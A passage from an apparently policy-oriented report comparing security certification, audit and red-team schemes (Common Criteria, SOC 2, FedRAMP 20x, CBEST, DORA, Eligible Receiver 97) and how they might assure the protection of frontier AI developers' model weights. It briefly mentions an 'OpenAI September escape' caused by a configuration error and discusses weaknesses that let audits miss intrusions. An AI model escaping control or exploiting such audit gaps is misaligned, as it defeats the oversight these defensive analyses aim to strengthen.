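Products that had passed more rigorous vulnerability analysis tended to have less severe flaws, with a correlation of −0.34, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. They had barely fewer flaws, however (−0.08). These figures exclude smart cards, and they don't prove that the evaluations improved the products, because vendors that seek higher levels may be more careful or make simpler products. Even so, the result suggests that some certificates carry useful information, despite the conflict of interest.

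### Patching and staying certified

A contract that requires certified products could push a developer towards the less secure choice. Suppose the developer's storage device has a certificate for version 4.1, a serious flaw becomes public, and the vendor releases version 4.2 the next day to fix it. Installing the update would make the device safer, but the device would no longer match its certificate. To keep using the certified version, the developer would have to leave the flaw unfixed.

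Common Criteria's main remedy is assurance continuity, which lets a vendor extend a certificate to a changed product without repeating the whole evaluation. It is often too slow for urgent patches. It can also leave buyers unsure what the vendor fixed, because the analysis of each change is confidential. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 updates to products with known flaws. One update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the original certificate. In another, the vendor changed only the instructions, to ensure that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off. Several vendors argued that the flaws lay outside the evaluated boundary, but gave their reasons only in the confidential analysis.

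The European Union created its own version of the scheme, EUCC, by a regulation in 2024. EUCC certificates expire, so a product needs another review to stay certified. Vendors must also monitor their products for vulnerabilities after certification, and analyse and deal with any they find. Certifiers can use the points table to judge a new attack. If the attack works and scores 15, for example, a product certified at AVA_VAN.5 no longer meets its claim.

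These duties should help with flaws that somebody discovers and reports, but they would do little about a flaw like EUCLEAK while it remained unknown. The vendor also still has a reason to play down its own flaws. EUCC doesn't remove the conflict over patches either, because the newer mechanisms still apply to a named version, as Patel points out.

Patel suggests a command that makes a device report whether it is running in its certified configuration. Some vendors already supply tools that do this. Such a command would be a form of continuous monitoring, and would catch a setting that an administrator changed temporarily and forgot to restore. However, an attacker who controlled the device might fake the report.

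### Why a company is harder to certify than a chip

Security chips are among the easiest complex products to certify. Roche explains that their makers deliberately limit them to a few functions, such as storing keys and signing documents, so that there is less to attack and check. Manufacturers also accept old-fashioned hardware and long delays to get the certificate, but evaluators still missed the EUCLEAK vulnerability.

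A frontier AI developer is much larger than a security product and changes every day. Engineers add servers, change permissions and install new software while researchers start new training runs. Patel notes that when a company releases software daily or weekly, an evaluation that takes months will certify a version that is already out of date. AI models are a further problem. Evaluators normally test a list of specified behaviours one at a time, but nobody can list everything a model might do, and retraining it produces a new version. If a developer used a model to watch for data theft, it would be unclear what the certificate should guarantee about that model.

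Patel describes two ways to certify products that change continuously. Certifiers could approve the process that produces new versions and check samples of the results, or they could certify a small core that rarely changes. The second option could work for parts of an AI developer's defences, such as the chips that hold keys, the encryption devices between sites and the hardware that limits how fast data can leave. These resemble the products Common Criteria was designed for. But the certificates would not cover a careless help desk or a stray copy of the weights. They would also have stayed valid during OpenAI's September escape, which depended on a configuration error.

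In 1970, before Common Criteria existed, a US defence task force led by Willis Ware distinguished between certifying a system's design and certifying each installation, including the staff and procedures around it. It also called for periodic recertification. Murdoch and colleagues point out that Common Criteria covers only the design. For an AI developer, most of the risk is probably in the installation, which is closer to what audits of whole organisations try to cover.

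## Audits of whole organisations: payment cards, SOC 2 and US government cloud

An auditor examining a whole organisation might check who can log in to which systems, how quickly engineers install updates, and whether former employees still have access. Since many software companies already undergo such audits, anyone who wanted to certify AI developers quickly would probably start by adapting an existing scheme.

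### How a SOC 2 report comes about

In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines the controls that protect customers' data and gives an opinion on them. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The company's management decides which services to include and describes how they work.
2. Management lists its own controls and states that they meet a set of broad criteria, which the US accountants' professional body publishes.
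3. The accountants, whom the company chooses and pays, interview staff and inspect samples of evidence, such as records of who approved new accounts.
4. They write a report containing their opinion, the tests they did and any failures they found.

A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year. Type 2 is much better evidence, since a company can fix its controls just for the day of a Type 1 audit. But the period is always in the past, so a customer who reads a report in June may be relying on tests of how the controls worked the year before.

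Accountants can also miss failures because they check only samples. Suppose 500 people left a company during the year, and five kept working logins by mistake. Accountants who check 25 of the 500 at random have about a 77% chance of missing all five. A favourable opinion might still be fair, since the company closed 99% of the accounts on time, but an intruder could get in with any one of the five remaining logins.

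The criteria don't specify which attackers a company must be able to stop either, so a company that could stop a capable criminal group and one that couldn't can both get clean opinions. Yet Corporate Compliance Insights describes how purchasing teams demand the report and then treat it as a reason to look no further.

### ISO 27001 and the card industry's standard

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its own risks, chooses controls to suit them, and shows an accredited body that it runs this process properly. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, leaves businesses that handle card data much less choice, because it has a long list of specific requirements.

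| | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the controls | Mostly the company | Mostly the company | Mostly the standard |
| Who checks them | An accounting firm | An accredited certification body | An approved assessor for the largest merchants; many smaller ones assess themselves |
| How often | Usually every year | In full every three years, with smaller audits in between | Every year, with network scans every three months |
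| Attack test | Optional | Optional | A yearly penetration test under the full standard |

People can still dispute whether a company complied after a breach, even though a specific list of requirements should make that easier to tell. Suppose a retailer passes its assessment in September, and in December thieves steal its customers' card numbers. Investigators find that in October an engineer gave a contractor access to the payment network without requiring a second login factor. A defender of the standard can argue that the retailer wasn't compliant when the theft happened, so the standard didn't fail.

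That reply could be correct every time and still be unhelpful. With a list that long, investigators who know roughly how the thieves got in can usually find at least one unmet requirement. They might find just as many at retailers that haven't been breached.

The reply also makes the certificate useless as a forecast. In September, the retailer's bank wanted to know whether thieves were likely to get the card numbers over the coming year. If the certificate counts only while the retailer stays compliant, and nobody discovers that it wasn't compliant until after a theft, the bank has learned almost nothing it can act on. An AI developer's customers would have the same problem if a certifier could respond to any theft of model weights by saying that the developer hadn't been compliant.

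A fairer test would follow every company that passed in a given year, including those that later fell out of compliance. The certificate would still be useful if 2% of these companies suffered thefts in the next twelve months, compared with 6% of similar companies without one.

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme would suit this kind of test because it is fairly simple. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who has access, and malware protection. At the lower level, an assessor reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's machines.

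An insurer could compare the claims of certified and uncertified customers, but the two groups probably differ in other ways. A company that seeks a certificate may already have a competent IT manager, who would have kept most intruders out anyway. The government could isolate the effect of certification by offering it free to a random half of the companies that want it and comparing the two halves a year later.

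Even a very good result would be weak evidence about protection against states, since the scheme concentrates on common attacks from the internet.

### The allegations against Delve

Any audit depends on the auditor doing the work. In March 2026, anonymous critics writing as DeepDelver accused Delve, a US start-up that sells compliance software, of helping customers skip that work. In *Delve*, they published links to a leaked spreadsheet and a set of leaked reports. Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of former customers and reports the group's claim that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

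IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the wider accusation that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. DeepDelver also claims that Delve hosted web pages listing security measures that its customers had never put in place.

Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. The company said the reports looked alike because they used standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Delve has since parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it, but that doesn't establish whether the allegations are true.

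Which passages match matters more than the figure of 493. The answer about templates is plausible for system descriptions, since two small companies that use the same cloud provider and compliance software might describe their systems in the same words. It would be a much weaker explanation for identical test results, because auditors who really examined hundreds of companies should have found different failures at different ones.

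Even if Delve did nothing wrong, the case exposes a weakness in how customers use these reports. A buyer normally sees one report from each supplier, so it couldn't notice that hundreds of reports matched. DeepDelver could compare them only because somebody leaked them. A regulator that received every report could compare them routinely and see whether an audit firm never found anything wrong.

The arrangement DeepDelver alleges would also give auditors the same bad incentive as Common Criteria laboratories, but the auditors would depend for future work on the compliance company that gathers the evidence and sends them customers.

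### How FedRAMP worked before its reform

FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, requires more than SOC 2. It has combined an outside assessment with monthly monitoring and yearly attack tests. Many of its controls come from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that the SL5 draft also builds on.

Under the older version of FedRAMP, called Rev5 in its latest form, a provider writes a long security plan and an independent assessor checks whether its systems match the plan. A government agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. After that, the provider scans for known software flaws every month and updates a list of weaknesses, with dates for fixing them. If the provider runs the scans itself, FedRAMP requires the assessor to watch or to verify the results in some other way.

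FedRAMP's *CSP Continuous Monitoring Strategy Guide* (2018) also calls for a yearly assessment, in which assessors test a fixed set of controls plus others that the authorising official selects. This makes it a little harder for a provider to maintain only the controls it knows will be tested.

The provider also has to undergo a penetration test every year. Rev5, which FedRAMP issued in May 2023, added a separate red team exercise. Cloud Security Alliance's *Recommendations for Self-Managed FedRAMP Red Team Exercises* (2024) explains that providers can hire an assessor to run the exercise, or run it themselves if an assessor vouches for the test plan. Running it themselves is cheaper and may suit providers with a strong internal team, but it also lets them choose who attacks them.

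On paper, this was a hybrid scheme, but FedRAMP's own staff now say that much of it had deteriorated. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that "continuous monitoring" had come to mean vulnerability scans for most people involved, and that providers mostly used their lists of planned repairs to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods. It adds that many people wrongly believed one authorisation meant the whole government had accepted the risk.

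FedRAMP was promoting a replacement when it published this, so it had some reason to be harsh about the old system. Still, operators of assurance schemes rarely describe so plainly how paperwork came to dominate them. A scan and a list of repairs are useful, but a provider could produce them every month without fixing its worst problems.

### The 2023 theft from Microsoft

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that several sources link to the Chinese government read the email of senior US officials, including the Commerce Secretary and the ambassador to China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US body of government and private experts that investigated major incidents. The Board found that the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and about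 500 related personal accounts, and had taken about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The group got in by forging login tokens. When someone logs in to a cloud service, its identity system issues a token, a piece of data that other services accept as proof of who the person is. The system signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who steals the key can forge tokens and impersonate any user the key covers.

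Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire in March 2021, but didn't. Microsoft had been replacing these keys by hand, but stopped altogether that year after the process caused a major outage, and it had no automatic alert for old keys. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let tokens signed with it work for business and government accounts. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to almost any mailbox on the service.

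Microsoft doesn't know how the group got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses and published a probable explanation in September 2023. It soon realised that it had no evidence for this explanation, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. The group may have got the key through an engineer at a company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft believes that the group had already broken into his device by then, and used it to enter Microsoft's network in 2021. An audit of Microsoft completed before the purchase would not have covered the engineer or his device.

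The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023, its security staff saw unusual access to the department's mail. The next day, a rule they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft. They could write the rule only because the department paid for a premium licence that included the necessary log. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion when Microsoft told it on 23 June.

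The Board found that the government's existing compliance rules "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". A provider could therefore pass an assessment without the controls that mattered most here. Repeating the same assessment every week wouldn't have helped much, because the main problem was its requirements.

The Board compared Microsoft with other large cloud companies, and each control it recommended was already in use at one or more of them. Google, for example, recorded many of its tokens in a database so that it could recognise ones it had never issued. These precedents make the Board's conclusion that the theft was preventable more convincing, although the Board may have benefited from hindsight, since after any intrusion it is easy to list the controls that would have stopped it.

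The failures differ in which kind of check might have exposed them:

| Failure | Automated check | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
| The 2016 key still worked | A simple rule on the age of keys would have flagged it | Testers might never have found the key unless Microsoft gave them one |
| A consumer key worked on government mail | Only a check that somebody had thought to write for this flaw | Testers given a consumer key could have tried it on business accounts |
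| Microsoft accepted tokens it had not issued | A check against a record of issued tokens would have caught them | Testers could have forged tokens and seen whether anyone noticed |
| Microsoft couldn't trace the theft of the key | A check that the right logs existed and went back far enough | Testers could have taken a dummy key and asked staff to trace it |

An ordinary yearly penetration test could easily have missed all four. The most useful test would have started by giving the testers a signing key, the kind of head start that Gekker and colleagues recommend. It would not have shown how someone might steal the key, but Microsoft couldn't determine that even after a real theft.

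The Board recommended that FedRAMP re-examine old authorisations of widely used services and hold special reviews after serious incidents. It also recommended that providers give customers security logs at no extra charge. CISA would check every year which of the recommended practices each major provider used, publish the answers and name any company that refused to provide information. A regulator could run similar yearly checks on AI developers and publish the results without issuing certificates. Outsiders could then compare developers, though thieves would also learn which ones lacked a particular control.

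### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP's 20x reform replaces many of the written plans with data that computers can read and check. Providers must show that they achieve measurable outcomes called Key Security Indicators. For Class C, the second-highest of four new levels, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods of checking each indicator. A recognised assessor must also have completed an independent assessment within the previous three months.

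Checking an indicator with two methods is considerably better than checking it with one. Suppose an indicator requires staff to use a second login factor. One program could read the login system's settings, and another could search the login records for anyone who got in without the second factor. If an administrator exempts a few accounts and the first program misses the change, the second might still detect it.

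The required frequency depends on the class. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) includes these intervals for 20x, some of which are only recommendations:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that machines and software are in the expected state | Monthly (recommended) | Every 7 days | Every 3 days | Not yet set |
| Look for weaknesses in anything likely to change (recommended) | Every 3 months | Monthly | Every 14 days | Every 7 days |
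| Reduce or fix the most dangerous weaknesses that attackers can reach from the internet (recommended) | 4 days | 4 days | 2 days | 12 hours |

Providers must check non-machine items, such as procedures, at least every three months. They must also treat an outdated statement about a control as a weakness and correct it. A SOC 2 auditor who samples last year's records can't provide evidence this recent.

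FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the new system's first pilot, in 2025, attracted 26 complete submissions, but staff could review only 13 because demand was higher than they expected. A second pilot drew 14 qualifying submissions, and FedRAMP granted its first authorisations in March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the final rules in June, and applications for Classes A to C opened in August.

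FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full Class C certification on 2 November. Class D, the strictest level, would matter most to a frontier developer but has the shortest record, because FedRAMP published the proposed requirements for its pilot only in October.

Most approved services still follow the old system. FedRAMP will accept new Rev5 applications until June 2027, and existing certificates will last until at least the end of 2028. But in June 2026, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scanning that most of these providers relied on "insufficient". They must follow the new rules on weaknesses from 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP says it will revoke the certificates of any that still don't after 7 March 2027.

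FedRAMP's firm deadline, backed by a real penalty, is a strength. Under most current rules, AI developers would probably face no penalty for outdated security evidence. But FedRAMP also has a reason to be lenient, because agencies depend on the services it certifies. Revoking a small supplier's certificate is much easier than revoking that of a company that runs email for many agencies.

Another weakness of Class A is that it relies on an existing outside assessment. The first kind FedRAMP accepted was the SOC 2 Type 2 report. If an accountant approved a fabricated report, FedRAMP could issue a certificate based on it. FedRAMP holds providers responsible for everything they submit, but a provider might not know that its auditor had not done the work properly.

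### What automated checks leave out

The automated checks in 20x should keep evidence current for anything a program can measure. An AI developer could run similar checks every hour to confirm that nobody has copied weights to an unapproved server or given a contractor access to the training cluster.

But the checks work only if the requirements are well chosen. The 2026 rules removed most of FedRAMP's fixed values, so providers now define their own. A good provider can choose something better than the old minimum, but a careless one could set an easy target, such as replacing keys every five years, and prove automatically that it always meets it. An assessor or customer would have to read the target and challenge it.

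An intruder can also succeed without breaking any rule that the programs check. Before June 2023, a program could have checked that a valid Microsoft key had signed every token used to open government mail, and the forged tokens would have passed. To find the flaw, someone had to ask whether the wrong kind of key might work and then try it.

Under its new rules, FedRAMP lists penetration tests and bug bounties among the "appropriate techniques" for finding weaknesses but sets no specific interval for either. In October 2026, it linked the old controls for penetration tests and red team exercises to the same general rule. Synack, which sells penetration tests, argues that the intent hasn't changed and that providers shouldn't assume they can stop testing. It says attack tests will usually contribute to the yearly independent assessment.

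Synack has an interest in that reading, but it may be right about what most assessors will expect. Even so, a provider that wanted to do less could argue that frequent scans and a small bug bounty satisfied the rule. Under Rev5, it would have had to explain why it hadn't done a penetration test that year.

Outsiders may also hear about fewer near misses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that providers must report incidents that affect the confidentiality or integrity of federal data, or are likely to, but no longer those that only potentially affect it. This should spare agencies many trivial reports. But providers will decide what is likely, often before they understand what happened. The State Department's first alerts in 2023, for example, pointed to activity that could have been normal.

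FedRAMP could fix the gap in attack testing fairly easily by setting a minimum frequency for these tests, as it does for automated checks, and by specifying what access the testers should start with. Class D would be a sensible place to begin because its requirements are still open and its services will hold the data that states most want to steal.

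## Attack tests that financial regulators require of banks

Financial regulators in the UK and the European Union make the most important banks undergo attack tests on their live systems. The Bank of England has run its scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The euro area's central banks have a similar framework called TIBER-EU, which authorities can choose to adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on how financial firms withstand cyberattacks and computer failures, makes such tests compulsory for many large institutions. DORA's testing rules follow TIBER-EU's method, and the central banks updated TIBER-EU in early 2025 to match them, according to the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025).

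### Which institutions have to test

Under DORA, the institutions that authorities identify must undergo an attack test at least every three years. An authority can ask an institution to test more or less often, according to the text of the law in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. The European Central Bank is the testing authority for the euro area's significant banks, according to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025).

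A technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), specifies which institutions the duty covers. By default, these are systemically important banks, the largest exchanges and insurers, the clearing houses and depositories that settle trades, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years. Authorities can exempt an institution if its risks don't justify a test, and they can add others, such as crypto companies.

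In the UK, regulators choose firms for testing as part of normal supervision. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can also request a test after an incident to check the repairs, and a firm can ask for one.

### How a test works

A DORA test starts when the authority notifies the bank. The bank appoints a control team, a few employees who manage the test and keep it secret from everyone who defends the network. In CBEST, the team consists of senior people at the top of the incident escalation chain. If the security staff notice the testers and want to shut down a payment system, their report reaches someone who knows about the test and can stop the shutdown.

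The control team writes a document that lists all the bank's critical functions, proposes which ones to test, and gives reasons for leaving out the others. The bank's management body and the authority must both approve it.

An outside intelligence firm then studies who might attack the bank and how. It looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software and revealing posts by employees, and proposes scenarios based on real attackers. Its report must include at least one scenario each for stealing confidential information, tampering with data and disrupting a service. The bank picks at least three scenarios, one of which may imitate a threat that doesn't exist yet.

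If the intelligence firm finds a serious security hole before the attack begins, the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires the firm to tell the control team immediately. The bank can then fix the hole and the testers can simulate it during the attack, so the bank doesn't have to stay vulnerable to keep the test realistic.

The testers attack live systems for at least twelve weeks and report every week to the control team and the authority's test managers. If the defenders catch them, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, testers and defenders can work together for a while, and that time counts towards the twelve weeks.

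After the test, the control team tells the defenders about it. The testers and defenders each write a report, and they replay the attack together to compare what the testers did with what the defenders saw. They also do a purple-teaming exercise, which can cover attacks that the testers couldn't finish. For every finding, the bank's repair plan must give the root cause, the proposed remedy and who is responsible.

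| Stage | DORA | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Scope due within six months of the notice | About 6 weeks |
| Intelligence | Typically about 4 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks, including planning and review |
| Reports | Testers' report within 4 weeks; defenders' report and replay within 10 weeks | Draft report usually within 2 weeks |
| Repairs | Plan due within 8 weeks of the authority accepting both reports | Plan takes about 4 weeks; supervised repairs take 6 to 12 months or longer |

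### Who may attack a bank

Under DORA, an outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, plus at least two other testers with two years each. Together, they must have worked on at least five earlier assignments. Their firm has to supply five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. The authority sees this evidence before the bank signs a contract and can reject the testers. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire testers who don't meet these requirements if it takes steps to manage the extra risk.

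The rules mostly measure experience rather than skill, so somebody who has spent five years doing undemanding tests could qualify to lead a team.

Some institutions can use their own employees as testers if the authority agrees, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. An institution that used its own staff whenever allowed and tested every three years would face an outside red team only once every nine years. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as in-house, so adding one consultant doesn't satisfy the rule. In-house testers must have worked for the institution, or for an IT company in the same group, for at least the past year. The intelligence firm must always be external, which should at least stop employees from choosing scenarios that suit them.

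### What the attestation leaves out

At the end of a DORA test, the authority gives the bank an attestation, which other EU authorities can use to recognise the test. It must record the dates of the test, the functions covered, any that the testers missed, the length of the attack phase, whether the bank used in-house testers, and which documents the authority examined, but it doesn't have to record whether the testers succeeded.

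A bank can lose its attestation by running the test improperly, for instance by failing to keep it secret, but not by having very poor security. Suppose testers reach one bank's payment system in the third week, without help and without being noticed. At another bank, the testers need help at every stage, and the defenders catch them twice. If both tests followed the rules, the two attestations could be identical except for the names and dates.

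An authority could add detail, because the European Commission's list is only a minimum. The bank must already send the authority a summary of the targets reached, the help given, the attacks detected and the flaws found. The results are therefore mainly for the supervisor, and customers have to trust the supervisor to act on them.

CBEST also has no pass mark. Instead, the regulators publish anonymous findings from each round of tests.

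### The faults that CBEST keeps finding

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments and counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The testers often exploited basic weaknesses:

- Unpatched systems, or systems with inconsistent settings.
- Weak passwords, and passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets or shared folders.
- Accounts with more access than their users needed.
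- Networks without enough internal barriers, including between systems for developing software and those in live use.
- Badly tuned monitoring that missed early signs of an attack or data leaving the network.
- Staff who fell for phishing, and help desks that did little or nothing to check who was calling.

The same firms had rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. They may study attackers well and still manage passwords badly, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with self-assessments.

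The Bank of England doesn't say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness, how many tactics failed, or how often the testers reached their final targets. The figure of 469 is therefore a poor measure of how secure the firms were. One attack involves many steps, and a more thorough team would record more of them.

In Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*, Carl Hunt of the consultancy Beyond Blue says that many of these weaknesses have lasted for years, including poor access control, weak internal barriers and inadequate training. Hunt has a commercial interest in saying so because he sells advice on resilience, but American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes the regulators as saying that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences.

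The published findings are not enough to show that the tests don't work. The regulators test different firms in different years, so the same fault may appear repeatedly even if every bank repairs what its own testers find. Testers also look for the easiest way in. A bank that reduces its badly stored passwords from 500 to 20 is safer, but a good team will probably still find one.

A list of common faults can miss large improvements in a bank's defences. Suppose testers attack the same bank in 2023 and 2026, and both times find a password in a spreadsheet. In 2023, they use the password to reach the payment system and stay unnoticed for two months. In 2026, the password they find opens only a minor system, and the defenders catch them in two days. The list would include badly stored passwords in both years.

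Regulators could settle much of this by publishing anonymous comparisons for firms that have had more than one test. The comparisons could show how long the testers took, how much help they needed and how quickly the defenders noticed them. The reports on individual tests should already contain most of this information.

Repairs may still be too shallow. The Bank of England warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place, and it encourages firms to check that their repairs reduce the risk. But the closing steps of a CBEST test require only progress updates and official confirmation that the bank has finished each repair. They don't require a second attack, so a bank could report a shallow repair as finished.

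### Whether banks can soften the test

The bank hires the testers and the intelligence firm, which gives both a reason to please it. The bank also helps set the scope. In CBEST, the regulator first names the important services, the bank proposes the systems behind them, and the two sides agree on what the testers should try to do. DORA lets the bank propose the functions as well, so the authority has to notice if something important is missing. The requirement to list every critical function and explain each omission should make such gaps easier to notice.

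The Bank of England tells testers to report a bank they suspect of manipulating a test. Its examples include excluding vulnerable systems, warning the security staff, changing the final report and pressing the testers for a good result. Contracts must also let the regulator see every draft, so a bank that softened a report might have to explain the changes. But a testing firm that reports its client will probably lose that client, and perhaps others. Regulators are trying to reduce this dependence by encouraging banks to change testers between tests and questioning those that don't.

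The lack of a pass mark probably helps too, because it gives the bank less reason to keep its payment system out of scope. Under CBEST, a bad test usually results in a long list of repairs. The bank still has some reason to hide its weaknesses, because repairs cost money and the regulator uses the test to form a view of the bank's security. The DORA rules encourage authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test, but the managers later help the supervisors interpret the findings.

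The recurring faults are modest evidence against capture. If testers had learned to please their clients, the published findings should have become more flattering over time, but regulators still report embarrassing basic failures after more than a decade. The evidence is only modest because testers could also please a client by reporting a few weak passwords and not looking for anything harder to fix.

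### How much the tests show about states

At CBEST's launch, Andrew Gracie of the Bank of England said it was meant to bring together the best threat intelligence from government and elsewhere, according to Private Banker International. In 2025, the attackers that testers most often imitated included highly capable state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders.

However, testers who imitate a state group's goals and known methods don't have its resources. The smallest outside team that DORA allows, three people working full time for twelve weeks, does about 0.7 person-years of work. RAND's OC4 operation involves roughly 145 times as much. Many banks presumably hire larger teams, but even thirty people would do far less work in twelve weeks than an OC4 operation involves.

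The testers also have to obey the law. The Bank of England notes that knowledge of a bank's internal networks is among the hardest to get by legal and ethical means, so the bank being tested gives the intelligence firm some information about its systems. CBEST may exclude physical attacks and attempts to knock services offline by flooding them with traffic. Scenarios based on past attacks are also unlikely to include techniques that a state has kept secret.

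Leg-ups make up for some of this. In CBEST, the plan for each stage sets its expected length and when the testers may ask for help. For example, the testers might have four weeks to get into the office network by phishing. If they fail, the control team gives them a laptop with an ordinary employee's account, and the report records this.

Gekker and colleagues instead suggest starting testers inside the network to imitate the strongest attackers. Making testers try to break in first shows how well the outer defences work, but takes weeks that they could spend testing the inner ones. Banks can do both, because CBEST also has malicious-insider scenarios, in which testers may start with a real user's profile and device. An AI developer worried mainly about attacks by states should probably spend most of the testing time on tests that start inside the network.

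At the end of a CBEST test, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have done with more time and resources. This is much weaker evidence than a successful attack. But the testers have just spent months testing the bank's defences, so they can judge better than most outsiders which barrier would fail next.

### What would have to change for AI developers

Much of the method would carry over easily to AI developers. DORA's scenarios for theft, tampering and disruption match threats that a developer should worry about: somebody copying the weights, corrupting a model or stopping a training run. The unofficial copy of the framework in *Implementation of the TIBER-EU framework* says that authorities need not limit the framework to finance.

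Most AI developers have no equivalent of a banking supervisor, which is the biggest obstacle to testing them this way. Somebody would have to order the tests, approve the scope, block unsuitable testers and follow the repairs for a year. Many of the leading developers are American, but American banking doesn't offer a strong model either. American Banker says the regular assessments of US banks pale in comparison with the UK's live tests.

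DORA's rules for technology suppliers offer a partial substitute. If the EU designated an AI developer as a critical supplier to banks, an EU overseer could inspect it and demand documents. According to EUR-Lex, a supplier that refused could face daily penalties for up to six months, which would add up to about 0.5% of a year's turnover. But the inspections cover systems that help to provide services to financial firms, so the overseer might have no right to inspect a cluster used only for training. The overseer can also inspect premises outside the EU only if the company consents and the other country's authorities do not object.

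Several AI developers may rent computers from the same cloud company, and a flaw there could expose all of them. DORA allows pooled tests, in which several institutions test a shared supplier together, with at least one scenario aimed at the supplier's own systems. Pooled tests would suit AI developers well, though the developers would have to trust one another with a plan for attacking a company they all depend on.

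The small number of developers would cause other difficulties. Findings can be kept anonymous when a round covers 13 firms, but less easily when it covers four or five developers. Waiting several years to combine more tests would make the lessons out of date. Few testers would have five previous assignments at AI developers, so an authority would have to accept other experience at first. Changing testers every time would also be hard if only two or three testing firms were good enough.

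A three-year interval between tests would be much too long, given how quickly AI models are getting better at hacking. Even a single CBEST test takes 9 to 12 months on average, long enough for a developer to move its weights or rebuild a training cluster. A developer could save time by keeping a permanent control team and a scope the authority had already approved. Testers could then start within weeks of a major change and still have twelve weeks for the attack.

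Testing on live systems would need different rules for different attacks. The European Commission accepts that tests may crash a bank's systems or damage its data, and requires the bank to manage those risks. A developer could accept similar risks in a theft test, where testers try to copy a dummy file from the real weight store. A tampering test is more dangerous because it could ruin a real training run.

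CBEST already lets testers stop a destructive attack at the point where they could do the damage. At an AI developer, testers might leave a harmless file in a folder that no training run reads, to prove that they could change the training data. A separate team could then try to corrupt a model on an isolated copy, as *AI Integrity* proposes.

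## Government red teams against US agencies and weapon systems

The US government has sent red teams against its own networks since at least 1997, and later against its weapons and civilian agencies. They got in, often easily, in nearly all the publicly known cases. The follow-up varied much more. Some of these organisations could largely decide for themselves whether to fix anything, whereas a supervisor follows the repairs when a bank does badly in a CBEST test.

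### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997, the US military's Joint Staff ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97 to see how the government would respond to an attack on its computers. About 30 specialists from the National Security Agency played the attackers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*, they used laptops from local shops and software from the internet, and could target only unclassified government systems.

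According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise Eligible Receiver 97*, a set of briefing slides, the team really broke into military systems but only simulated its attacks on power systems and emergency phone lines, using weaknesses that the organisers believed existed. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the team had really penetrated the computers controlling city power grids, which the slides contradict. The military targets included the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, which the team entered on the first day, according to SC Media's *Book 'Dark Territory' chronicles how NSA hacked DoD command-control systems*.

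Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, quotes the team's chief targeting officer as saying that they used only about 30% of what they could have. Such details deserve some caution, because he was describing his own team's success and much of the official record is still secret. But the slides support the main finding that the military had little ability to detect an attack and no structure for coordinating its defence.

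The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* lists briefings on the results to top commanders and a presidential commission on infrastructure within two weeks. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre later warned publicly that American infrastructure was "wide open to disruption", according to E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*.

Yet in February 1998, intruders broke into military computers across the country through a well-known software flaw. Officials worried that a foreign power was preparing a larger attack, possibly connected to US operations in the Gulf. The FBI traced the intrusions to two 16-year-olds in California. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the episode confirmed the findings of the exercise eight months earlier, including the lack of adequate intrusion detection.

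In December 1998, the Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks, and this task force eventually became US Cyber Command. Martelle says the exercise led directly to the task force, but the teenagers' real attack probably contributed too, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

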